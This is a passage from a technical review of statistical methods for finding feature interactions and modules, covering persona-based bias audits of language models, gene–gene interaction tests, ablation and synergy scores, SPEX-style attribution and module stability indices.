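The criterion can also miss real interactions. An interaction of 1.5 points in the same direction as the combined effect raises the distance from 5 to 6.5, but one of the same size at a right angle to it raises the distance only to about 5.2. If being Muslim lowered anxiety by four points instead, the two effects would nearly cancel. An interaction of 1.5 points could then move Muslim women at most 2.5 points from the reference, so the audit would report nothing.

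Rahul and colleagues propose a test called Addis, which instead measures how far a subgroup is from the additive prediction. An interaction of 1.5 points then counts as 1.5 in any direction.

### Why shuffled labels are the wrong comparison

Any such distance can be positive by chance, so a test needs a null distribution, the range of distances expected when there is no real difference. Audits often estimate it by shuffling the identity labels across personas and recalculating the distances many times.

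Shuffling removes the main effects along with the interactions. After shuffling, women and Muslims no longer differ from anyone else, so every group lies close to the average and no subgroup lies much farther out than its two identities. In the original data, Muslim women are 5 points from the reference and Muslims are 4, an excess of 1 that comes entirely from main effects. Because this excess is well above the shuffled values, the test correctly detects that identity matters, but the audit reports this as an interaction.

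Addis creates its null datasets by flipping residuals, which keeps the main effects. An excess of 1 would appear in those datasets too, so it would no longer look unusual.

A test also has to account for the number of subgroups. Testing 738 of them separately at the 5% level would produce about 37 false flags on average. Addis puts the values for subgroups of different sizes on a common scale, then records the largest value in each null dataset. It flags a subgroup only if its value exceeds 95% of these maxima, so no more than 5% of datasets should have any false flags.

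### Results on the persona benchmark

The table shows the effects of the distance measure and the null distribution separately. The error columns come from datasets with no planted interactions, while recall and precision come from datasets with planted interactions of one standard deviation. All results use the nine summary scores.

| Measure | Null data | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Recall | Precision |
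|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common criterion | Shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 0.06 |
| Common criterion | Flipped residuals | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 0.99 |
| Addis | Flipped residuals | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 0.99 |

Changing only the null data removed almost all the false flags, so the shuffling had caused them. The misses remained because the common criterion still depends on the direction of the interaction. For planted shifts of 0.8 standard deviations, its recall with the better null data was 93% when the shift pointed along the combined effect and 35% when it was at a right angle to that effect. Recall with Addis was 90% and 97%, respectively.

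The 8.7% is above the intended 5%, but its 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 24.4%. A larger run on one model's answers gave 5.4%.

These results also affect how to read published audits. On the real answers of 13 language models, the common criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52 subgroups per model on average. It flagged more, 66, when there were no interactions, so the number of flags is poor evidence that interactions exist. Addis flagged 22 subgroups per model, and the two methods agreed on only about nine.

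A common alternative to Addis fits a regression with an interaction term to each answer separately. With ordinary standard errors, which assume equal noise in all subgroups, it raised a false flag in every dataset of individual answers. With standard errors that allow for unequal noise, it did so in 3.3% of these datasets, compared with 4.7% for Addis. Data generated from a formula with equal noise in every row would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of standard errors.

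The separate regressions have an advantage when an interaction affects only one of the 82 answers. The version that allows for unequal noise found 97% of such interactions, while Addis found 53% because it averages over all answers. But only about half of the regressions' flags were correct, compared with 98% for Addis.

These recall figures all depend on the size of the planted shift. When Rahul and colleagues planted five randomly chosen subgroups in the summary scores, Addis's recall was 95% for a shift of one standard deviation, 52% for half a standard deviation and 2% for a fifth. A short list from a real audit therefore does not rule out many weak interactions.

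### How rounding creates interactions

The results so far use continuous answers, but the questionnaires allow only whole numbers on a four- or five-point scale. Suppose a model's underlying score for a persona is 2.2, and two attributes each add 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answer changes only when both attributes are present, even though the underlying scores are additive.

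Rahul and colleagues measured the effect of rounding by applying it to data without planted interactions. Almost all of the 738 subgroups then departed slightly from the additive prediction, but only about three per dataset departed enough that Addis would probably detect it. The main analysis does not count flags in these subgroups as false. The next table gives the results, with recall and precision for planted shifts of two standard deviations.

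| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 20% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Common criterion, flipped residuals | 5% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Common criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66% | 0.18 |
| Separate regressions, unequal noise allowed | 99% | 59% | 0.20 |
| Separate regressions, ordinary errors | 100% | 86% | 0.20 |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 0.02 |

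MAIHDA, a method from epidemiology, adds a separate random effect for each subgroup to an additive model. PERMANOVA tests a pair of attributes, such as gender and caste, as a whole, so it cannot identify which values interact. Flagging one pair flags an average of about 53 subgroups, so PERMANOVA's precision of 0.02 mostly reflects scoring by subgroup. The pair of attributes would be the right unit for someone looking for feature modules.

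The common criterion with flipped residuals does surprisingly well here, but only when the interactions are very large. It then has fewer false alarms than Addis and only slightly lower recall. At one standard deviation, its recall is 5%, compared with 30% for Addis.

Addis's 20% failure rate does not count interactions caused by rounding as mistakes. If every flag counts as false, Addis fails in 40% of the datasets. Rahul and colleagues report both figures because a literal reading of their preregistered plan requires the stricter one. The more lenient rule also uses Addis's own scale to decide which subgroups to exempt, but this does not explain Addis's lead over the separate regressions, which still failed in at least 96% of datasets when the exemption was wider.

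In a control experiment, Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but replaced the average answers with additive ones. Addis then raised a flag in 4.7% of 2,600 datasets, as intended. The test works on rounded answers, and the extra flags come from interactions present in those answers. These interactions matter to someone auditing the model's outputs, but not to someone who wants to know how the model combines attributes before rounding.

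Some tools detect the same pattern that rounding produces. HInter, for example, reports a hidden bias when changing two identity words together alters an answer but changing either word alone does not. In simulated additive data, it flagged nearly every questionnaire item.

### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists met the problem with shuffled labels earlier, when searching for interactions. In *A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods*, Edwards, Turner and colleagues (2010) study MDR, a method that searches for the combination of genetic variants that best separates patients from healthy people, then shuffles the disease labels to test whether the result is significant. In simulations with main effects but no interactions, MDR and a version for family data together returned 591 significant results. In an analysis of Alzheimer's disease, every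 combination of two or three variants that included the gene APOE was significant, because APOE has a strong main effect.

Edwards and colleagues then kept the shuffling but switched to a statistic that measures only the interaction term of a regression, and found one significant result in 800 simulated datasets. In *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, a study of breast cancer, an ordinary permutation test gave the same results, to two decimal places, as null data simulated from main effects alone. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* states that regular permutation is not valid for gene–gene interactions. This seems too broad, because the problem occurs when the statistic responds to main effects.

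Trained neural networks are a more difficult case. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, took real variants from ten genes in the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people, and simulated a trait with six interacting pairs of genes. They trained networks on these data and calculated interaction scores related to SHAP. They then compared three kinds of null data, retraining the networks on each:

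- the trait values, shuffled across people;
- the residuals from an additive model, shuffled and used alone as the target;
- the same shuffled residuals, added back to the predicted main effects.

With either of the null datasets that lack main effects, most non-interacting pairs tested positive. With the main effects added back, the test correctly rejected those pairs, and its error rate was accurate on data without interactions. Cui and colleagues explain that a network trained without main effects learns a very different internal representation of the genes, so its scores are not comparable. A score that measures only interaction may therefore not be enough for explanation methods that rely on a trained model.

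Genetic benchmarks can also test how correlated features affect the detection of interactions, which the persona benchmark cannot do because its attributes are nearly independent. For *Performance of epistasis detection methods in semi-simulated GWAS*, Chatelain, Durand and colleagues (2018) generated artificial genomes that reproduce the correlations between variants in real European samples. They then simulated a disease under 234 scenarios, 18 of them without interactions. Two of the five methods compared, fastepi and IndOR, produced more false positives when the variants that caused the disease were correlated.

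### What the benchmarks assume

A generator can favour a method that shares its assumptions. Addis assumes that each residual is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a generator that flips residuals makes this true by construction. With a generator that shuffles residuals across personas, which does not force this symmetry, Addis raised a false flag in between 3.8% and 7.0% of datasets for five language models. The shared assumption therefore does not seem to explain Addis's low error rate.

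The choice of planted interactions had a larger effect. The 84% recall comes from a pattern of gender identity and sexual orientation that Addis had already flagged in real answers, and Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison. With five randomly chosen subgroups and individual answers, Addis found 56% of the planted interactions at one standard deviation, while the separate regressions that allow for unequal noise found 84%.

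Cui and colleagues' experiments show the same dependence. In their main simulation, the variants in each gene combine into one value, and these values then interact. Their network has the same two stages, and it beat every competitor. When they planted simple products of single variants instead, methods that use one variant per gene did slightly better than the network. Those methods also generally had more power on the real UK Biobank traits, and Cui and colleagues suspect that most real interactions are simple.

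Planted shifts may also be too regular. Every persona in a chosen subgroup moves by the same amount, whereas a natural interaction might affect only some of them or depend on a third attribute. Rahul and colleagues tried planting an interaction among three attributes. Addis flagged it only when it was large, and then reported only the three pairs it contains, so a reported pair may be part of a larger module.

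Removing interactions requires first defining them. Flipping residuals removes non-additive effects on the outcome scale, while Chatelain and colleagues define interactions on the log-odds scale. IndOR uses a biological definition in which one gene masks the effect of another, so some of its false alarms may result from this difference in definition.

Even with an agreed scale, planting one interaction creates others. Suppose a balanced table has three gender identities and four orientations, and an experimenter raises the answers of queer transgender personas by 1 point. The additive model absorbs half of that shift into its main effects, which changes its predictions for all the other personas.

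| Subgroup | Departure from the additive prediction |
|---|---|
| Transgender and queer | +0.50 |
| Transgender, another orientation | −0.17 |
| Queer, another gender identity | −0.25 |
| All others | +0.08 |

All twelve subgroups now interact under the definition Addis uses, although the experimenter changed only one. An answer key that lists only that one would count correct detections of the other eleven as false positives. The same effect appears in the real answers. Addis flagged queer men in 12 of the 13 models, but queer men remained significant in only four after Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender personas to the additive model.

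## Removing modules and measuring the effect

Planted interactions provide an answer key, but only for data that an experimenter has altered. A removal test replaces a module's values in the original data and measures how much the finished model's behaviour changes. In Moradi's algorithm, this ablation drop is

drop(*M*) = *E*(original predictions) − *E*(predictions with module *M* replaced),

where *E* is a metric that the user chooses. The user also chooses the replacement values and whether to retrain the model, and each choice can change the result.

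### Output or accuracy

*E* can be the model's output for a single row or a measure of accuracy such as *R*², the share of the target's variance that the model explains. Measuring the output shows how the model uses a module and requires no labels, while measuring accuracy shows whether that use helps. Removing a module that the model uses only to fit noise can change many predictions without lowering accuracy on new data.

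The average output over a whole dataset is a poor choice for *E*. Replacing a module with values from random rows raises an additive model's predictions in some rows and lowers them in others, so the average drop is zero for every module. If *E* is an error, removing a useful module raises it, so the drop is negative.

Measuring how much performance drops without a module requires removing the module's features together. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), a study of bicycle traffic, explains that adding up single-feature scores does not give a group's importance, because when one feature is shuffled, the model still has all the others, including any that carry the same information. The study therefore shuffles all the features of a group in the test data and measures the change in performance.

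### What replaces the features

Replacement values can affect the model's output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that replacing pixels with zero or an average adds black or grey dots to an image, which the model may treat as information. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes visible. For text, the paper replaces a word with a mask token and argues that this adds no artificial signal. This argument is most convincing for models trained with such masks.

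Tabular data have a similar problem with combinations of values. Suppose two yes/no features always agree, and a model predicts 1 when both are on and 0 when both are off. Marginal replacement, which ignores the other features, creates rows with one feature on and one off. No training row looked like this, so the model's output there is arbitrary. If that output is 0, turning off either feature in a row with both on changes the prediction from 1 to 0, but if it is 1, the prediction stays the same. Two models can therefore agree on every real row and still show different drops when a feature is removed.

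Conditional replacement avoids these rows, and Moradi recommends it. But when the second feature is on, the first can only be replaced with "on", so replacing either feature alone changes nothing. This happens even if the model uses only one of them, so the test can't show which one it uses. Conditional replacement also needs a second model of how the features occur together, whose errors affect the drop. For Moradi's module of 43 features, this second model would have to generate 43 plausible values at once.

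Modules reduce the problem if features that depend on each other are in the same module. A tester can then replace all of a module's values with those from a single other row, which preserves the correlations inside the module and breaks only those with other modules.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of replacement can matter. It removes groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages gave a gap of 0.75 between the strongest and second-strongest interactions between groups, while replacing them with zeros gave a gap of 0.41. The three interactions ranked in the same order in every condition, so their ranking was more reliable than their sizes.

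### Retraining the model

Retraining makes replacement values unnecessary, because the tester deletes the module's columns and fits a new model to the rest. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) notes that the computation quickly becomes heavy for single features but can be feasible for a small number of groups. Moradi's worked example has 104 features in twelve modules. Removing each feature and each pair of features would require 5,460 new models, compared with 78 for each module and each pair of modules.

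However, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) explains that retraining measures what a new model could learn, not what the existing model uses. If two features are copies of each other, a model retrained without one will use the other and perform just as well, even if the original model relied entirely on the deleted feature. Retraining is therefore better for studying the data than for auditing a particular model.

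### What joint removal shows

Moradi uses ablation drops to measure whether two modules interact:

Syn(*A*, *B*) = drop(*A* and *B* together) − drop(*A*) − drop(*B*).

The simplest case has one feature in each module. Both features are 1, the replacement value is 0, and *E* is the model's output.

| Model | Drop of *A* | Drop of *B* | Joint drop | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* AND *B* | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
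| *A* + *B* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *A* OR *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the AND model, the prediction needs both features, so removing one destroys it and removing the second has no further effect. In the OR model, either feature is enough on its own, so the prediction changes only when both are removed. A positive Syn can therefore indicate that two features are substitutes for each other.

The same holds for any output. Let *f*₁₀ be the output with *A* kept and *B* replaced, and so on. Then

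Syn = (*f*₁₁ − *f*₀₀) − (*f*₁₁ − *f*₀₁) − (*f*₁₁ − *f*₁₀) = −(*f*₁₁ − *f*₁₀ − *f*₀₁ + *f*₀₀),

which is the four-corner sum with its sign reversed. For the 400,000 house, Syn is −100,000, although a good location makes size more valuable.

Moradi interprets a positive Syn as synergy. Modules of education and income features had a positive value, which Moradi considers consistent with a nonlinear interaction between human capital and earnings. But Moradi defines the drop as the original score minus the ablated score, so when higher scores are better, modules that substitute for each other produce a positive Syn. Substitution is plausible here because education and income carry overlapping information.

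The confusion probably arises because many methods add features instead of removing them. Starting with no features, the AND model gains 1 when both features are added and 0 when either is added alone, so its score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, while the OR model scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this convention in *SPEX* and correctly interpret negative interactions between image patches of the same dog as redundancy.

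The opposite mistake is to infer redundancy from a joint effect that is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) draws this inference from removing pairs of internal features from a model of gene activity, where the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.74. In the AND model the ratio is 0.5, although neither feature can replace the other.

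A positive Syn does not prove substitution either. Oh points out that an OR with both inputs on has the same interaction value as an AND with one input off. This holds, for example, when each feature is independently on in half of the rows and replacement values come from random rows.

| Case | Drop of *A* | Drop of *B* | Joint drop | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
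| AND, *A* on, *B* off | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

In the second case, *B* blocks *A* instead of substituting for it. Oh distinguishes the two cases by also measuring the effect of the other features on their own. Fixing *B* at its actual value raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1 in the OR case and lowers it from 0.25 to 0 in the AND case. Labels based on this comparison were right about three quarters of the time for each kind of case, whereas interaction values alone could not separate the two kinds.

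*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves more generally that no single signed score can represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. Shamail and McWhite keep more information by recording how a feature's contribution depends on the order in which features are added. When features are redundant, only the first one added contributes. For removal tests, reporting all three drops along with Syn would be enough to distinguish the two cases in the table.

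### Correlated modules and *R*²

Even an additive model can have a large positive Syn if the metric is *R*² and the modules are correlated. The next table assumes a model that predicts the target perfectly, two normally distributed features with variance 1, and random replacement values. When both features are removed together, their replacement values come from the same random row.

| Model | Correlation | Replacement | Drop of either feature | Joint drop | Syn |
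|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ | 0 | Marginal | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0 | Marginal | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.9 | Marginal | 0.53 | 2.00 | +0.95 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.9 | Conditional | 0.10 | 2.00 | +1.80 |

The drops can exceed 1 because random values make the predictions worse than a constant guess. When a tester replaces both correlated features, the two errors usually have the same sign, and squaring their sum makes the joint drop larger than the separate drops combined. Conditional replacement increases Syn further, because each feature's replacement stays close to its real value while the other feature remains. Moradi's positive score for education and income could therefore come from a model with no interaction.

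Moradi's worked example may show the same effect. The drops in *R*² for its twelve modules range from 0.000 to 0.026 and add up to only 0.059. Replacing every feature would remove all of the model's explanatory power. If the model explains much more than 6% of the variance and the test replaced the values fully, the modules must contain overlapping information, so that the others partly compensate when one is removed.

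### Why a large drop does not confirm a module

A large drop shows that a group contains something important, but not that its features belong together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, illustrate this with the function

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃*x*₄.

When all four features are 1, replacing *x*₁ and *x*₂ with zero lowers the output by 2, and replacing *x*₃ and *x*₄ with zero lowers it by 0.1. Yet only *x*₃ and *x*₄ interact with each other. The drop in output after ablation measures what *GRANITE* (2026) calls a group's joint influence, which includes main effects.

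The drop also doesn't reliably show which features belong in a module. Adding irrelevant features to {*x*₃, *x*₄} leaves its drop at 0.1, and adding *x*₁ raises it to 1.1. Omitting a feature may not change the drop either, since removing *x*₃ alone also gives a drop of 0.1. A method that reports large groups containing the most important features will therefore do well on this test, whether or not those groups are the correct modules.

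### Matched random groups

One remedy is to compare a module with random groups of the same size whose features have similar individual importance. If the groups match only in size and most features hardly matter, any group of important features will beat a typical random group.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses random masking as a control for models that combine text and images. It keeps the most important 10% of features, forms pairs with one feature from each source, and masks 5% of these pairs. On all three datasets, masking the pairs with the highest interaction scores lowered performance more than masking random pairs from the same pool, whether pairs were ranked by synergy or by redundancy.

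When controls are matched on individual importance, a true module can have a smaller or larger joint drop than its controls, depending on how its features interact. Take the model *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄, with all features at 1 and removed features set to 0. Removing any single feature lowers the output by 1, so all pairs are matched. Removing the true module {*x*₁, *x*₂} also lowers the output by 1, while removing any other pair lowers it by 2. If *x*₁ OR *x*₂ replaces the product, removing either feature alone has no effect, so the matched controls are irrelevant features and the module has the larger joint drop.

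A matched test should therefore look for a difference in either direction. This also makes the result for synergistic pairs in the multimodal study harder to interpret. When two features depend on each other, removing both should cause a smaller drop than removing two equally important independent features. The larger drop for synergistic pairs may therefore mean that they contained the more important features within the top 10%.

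Group size affects interactions as well as drops, since larger groups have more pairs of members that could interact. *Mechanistic Tomography* divides each interaction between two groups of heads by the number of pairs across them. After this division, the strongest interaction was 6.8 times the second-strongest when head outputs were replaced with averages, and 5.3 times when they were replaced with zeros. The divided values are averages over pairs, so they don't identify which heads interact.

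### Testing the boundaries

A more direct test is whether effects are additive across module boundaries. If modules do not interact, removing any combination of them lowers the output by the sum of their separate drops. The next table applies this test to *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄, again with ones as inputs and zeros as replacements.

| Proposed modules | Separate drops | Joint drop | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|
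| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 and 2 | 3 | −1 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 |

The test rejects the second proposal, which separates *x*₁ from *x*₂. It accepts the third, although *x*₃ does not belong with the first two features, and it would also accept a single module containing all four. Finding modules that are too large requires a second check inside each module. If a module can be split into two parts with a Syn of zero, those parts do not need to be together. By this check, {1, 2, 3} splits into {1, 2} and {3}, and {3, 4} splits as well.

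A module of five features has only 15 possible splits into two parts, but one of 43 features has more than four trillion. For large modules, testers would have to sample the splits or start from pairs of features. They would also need many rows and replacement values, because an interaction can be zero at one point and large at another. They should measure the drop in the model's output rather than in *R*², which can make additive modules look as if they interact. Conditional replacement has the same effect on correlated modules, so this test needs marginal or fixed replacement values, even though they create unrealistic inputs.

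### Remove and retrain

In 2020, Janizek and colleagues introduced Integrated Hessians and proposed an early removal test for interactions. They adapted the test from Remove and Retrain, a benchmark for single features. Remove and Retrain removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest and then retrains the model. The method whose ranking makes performance fall fastest scores best.

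Removing both features of a pair would also have removed their main effects, so Janizek and colleagues altered the target instead. They generated ten independent, normally distributed features and built the target from 20 of the 45 possible pairs, each with a random weight. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term by random noise. For example, in the target 0.5*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.3*x*₁*x*₃, removing the first term makes 74% of the variance unpredictable, compared with 26% for the second. The error therefore rises faster when a method ranks the stronger interaction first.

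A neural network was retrained five times after each removal, and the test was repeated with five types of interaction, including products, maxima and cosines. Integrated Hessians beat three of the four competing methods and tied with the fourth, an approximation of the Shapley Interaction Index. That approximation was much slower and would have needed about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 rows with 500 features.

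The test doesn't fully separate interactions from main effects, because the noise multiplies the whole term. For instance, the maximum of two features equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + |*x*₁ − *x*₂|/2, and the additive first part accounts for 73% of its variance. A method that ranked pairs by their main effects could do well on such terms. Of the five types of term, only the product has no main effects here. Like the other tests with planted structure, this one requires a target with known terms, so it can't be used to evaluate modules on real data.

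### Predicting unseen ablations: SPEX

Recent work on language models tests whether a list of interactions can predict the output after many different removals, rather than whether removing one group causes a large drop.

SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, explains one input at a time. The features are words, sentences or image patches, and a mask specifies which ones to remove. For a movie review, the output is the model's score for "positive". For a question, it is a measure of how likely the model is to still generate its original answer. SPEX represents this output as a weighted sum of terms, one for each influential set of features. Each term is +1 or −1, depending on whether the mask keeps an even or odd number of the set's features.

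An input with 1,000 words has far too many sets of words to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few sets matter and that most of these are small. It uses masks that combine the effects of many candidate sets in each measurement, then separates those effects with a decoding algorithm from error-correcting codes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the assumption does not hold.

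Faithfulness is the *R*² between the predicted and actual outputs on 10,000 random masks per input. The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods (LIME and Banzhaf values) and, where one could run, with the best method that tries all interactions up to a fixed size. HotpotQA and DROP are question-answering datasets.

| Dataset and input length | SPEX | Additive | All interactions up to a fixed size |
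|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Movie reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

The gap between SPEX and the additive methods is good evidence that interactions matter, especially in short HotpotQA inputs. On long inputs, SPEX still leaves between a quarter and half of the variation unexplained.

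The faithfulness scores for the shortest inputs are less informative than they look, because many of the test masks had probably occurred in training. Eleven features allow only 2,048 different masks, but SPEX collected 16,128 outputs for inputs of 8 to 11 features. For longer inputs, the problem is that a random mask removes each word with probability one half, so a review of 1,000 words almost always loses between 450 and 550 of them. Faithfulness then measures how well SPEX predicts the model's output for text missing about half its words, not for text with small changes.

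In a second test, which removes fewer features, SPEX selects the features whose removal should change the output most, and Kang and colleagues measure the actual change. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as methods limited to pairwise interactions on movie reviews, and better than all competitors on HotpotQA and DROP. This test also measures joint influence, so it does not confirm which features belong to each reported interaction.

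Faithfulness scores the whole list of interactions at once, so it doesn't confirm individual ones. Kang and colleagues therefore also compare the interactions with sentences that people marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are a flat set, which may not match the structure of SPEX's interactions, and that the method was tested on only a handful of datasets.

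### ProxySPEX

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model outputs for each explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on random masks, trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs from the masks, and calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model on 1,000 test masks per input.

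The trees work well because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones. Butler and colleagues removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest terms, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest terms. Part of this pattern follows from how the method represents the output. An AND of three words becomes eight terms of equal size, one for each subset of the words, including the empty one. A single three-word module therefore appears as several interactions, which someone has to combine to recover the module.

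The assumption can also fail, for example when the function is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, a purely three-way product of features coded +1 and −1. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did poorly on functions with a few large interactions and no such hierarchy. Butler and colleagues warn that the reported interactions may not represent the model's reasoning when the trees predict its outputs badly.

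Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the outputs of some heads to zero and measured accuracy on history questions, then used the interactions ProxySPEX found to choose which heads to remove. On separate test questions, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned with an additive method or with the best of 5,000 random choices. The random choices control for the number of heads removed, but not for how important each head is individually.

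A follow-up experiment with SPEX replaced words with synonyms instead of masks, which kept the text realistic. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing only those with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would test whether "trolley" belongs in the group.

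## Repeating the discovery on new data

A removal test examines one fitted model. If that model learned a module from noise in its training rows, removing the module changes the predictions, as removing a real one would. Repeating the discovery on a second sample can expose such modules because the noise is different. How much a repetition shows depends on what changes between the runs.

### What can change between runs

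| What changes | What disagreement between runs can expose |
|---|---|
| Training rows | Patterns that the model learned from noise in one sample |
| Model seed | Arbitrary choices in training, when many models fit equally well |
| Model family | Patterns that only one kind of model learns |
| Explanation method | Dependence on how the method divides credit among features |
| Background data | Dependence on the replacement values |
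| Clustering settings and seed | Groups that come from a cutoff or from the starting point of the search |

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability as robustness to the sampling of the data and to the algorithm's own randomness, which covers the first two rows and the clustering seed. Disagreement in the other rows is not always an error. For example, marginal and conditional replacement measure different things, so a module that appears with only one of them may be correct for what that one measures. If a rerun changes several of the table's factors at once, nobody can tell which one altered the modules.

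*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) describes the ideal test for varying the training rows, which draws several datasets independently from the same population. Most researchers have only one dataset, so they use the bootstrap instead, drawing rows from it at random with replacement. Any two resamples then share about 40% of the original rows. A chance pattern in the original data, such as one caused by a few unusual claims in one region, can therefore recur in most of the reruns.

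The steps a rerun repeats also determine what it tests. Moradi uses 200 bootstrap resamples to measure stability but trains models with only three seeds, on fixed splits of the data, so the resamples seem to reuse the same fitted models and their attributions. This tests whether there are enough explained predictions to estimate the similarities between features, but not whether the model learned noise, because the same noise is in every resample of its attributions.

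### The Module Stability Index

Moradi's Module Stability Index is the average overlap between matched modules across reruns. The overlap of a module *M* and its match *M*′ is their Jaccard similarity,

*J* = |*M* ∩ *M*′| / |*M* ∪ *M*′|,

which is the number of features in both modules divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical modules and 0 for modules with no feature in common.

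Suppose the first run finds {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a rerun finds {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Only feature 3 has moved. The first module and its match have two features in common out of three in total, and the second module and its match have three out of four, so the index is (2/3 + 3/4)/2 = 0.71.

The score of 0.71 means little without a chance baseline. Six features can be divided into a group of two and a group of four in 15 ways. Six of these score 0.71 against the original modules and nine score 0.325, so random groups of these sizes average 0.48. Subtracting this average and rescaling so that a perfect match still scores 1 gives (0.71 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.44. The Adjusted Rand Index, which also corrects for chance, gives 0.32 for the same two runs.

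The baseline depends heavily on module size. Suppose a method puts 45 of 50 features into one leftover module and the other five into a second. A random set of 45 features overlaps the large module by 0.82 on average, while a random set of five overlaps the small one by 0.06. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore no better than chance for the large module but far above chance for the small one.

Scoring each module separately avoids mixing stable modules with unstable ones. Hennig warns that the same clustering can contain very stable and extremely unstable clusters, and proposes a similar index for each cluster. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* explains that this index compares each original cluster with the most similar one in the resampled data. Two original clusters can therefore share a match. If a rerun puts all six features of the example into one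 group, each module overlaps it by 0.5. Any three of the six features would have the same overlap, so the score is no better than chance. Matching each group only once would leave the second module unmatched and give an index of 0.25. Moradi uses one-to-one matching to compare modules between subpopulations but does not specify the rule for the index.

Researchers studying the selection of single features have dealt with the same problem for longer. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* takes the number of features that two selections share and corrects it for chance. Nogueira and colleagues proposed a measure that also handles selections of different sizes. *FSDEM* (2024) notes that this measure is 0 for random selection and 1 at best, and *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) states that only identical selections reach the maximum.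 *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) shows that the chance correction matters in practice. It scored all 16,384 pairs of selections from seven features, and the one adjusted measure without a chance correction behaved very differently from the rest.

### Stable but wrong

A method that returns the same modules for every dataset has a perfect stability index. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál made this point about clustering in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). Their simplest example is an algorithm that always puts everything into one cluster.

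A method can also respond to the data and still repeat the same mistake. In the five-feature example, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are correlated in every sample, so someone looking for interactions would find the same false module in each rerun.

The default similarity in Modules of Influence can even produce a stable module from features that are neither correlated nor interacting. Take an additive model with 30 independent features, and let each feature keep links only to its ten most similar features. For each feature, divide the average size of its attributions by their root mean square. This ratio is 1 if the attributions all have the same size, and lower if their size varies. The default similarity of two independently varying columns is the product of their ratios, so every feature is most similar to the ten other features with the highest ratios. Only the top eleven features are among one another's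 ten most similar, so with enough rows the procedure links these eleven and no others in every rerun.

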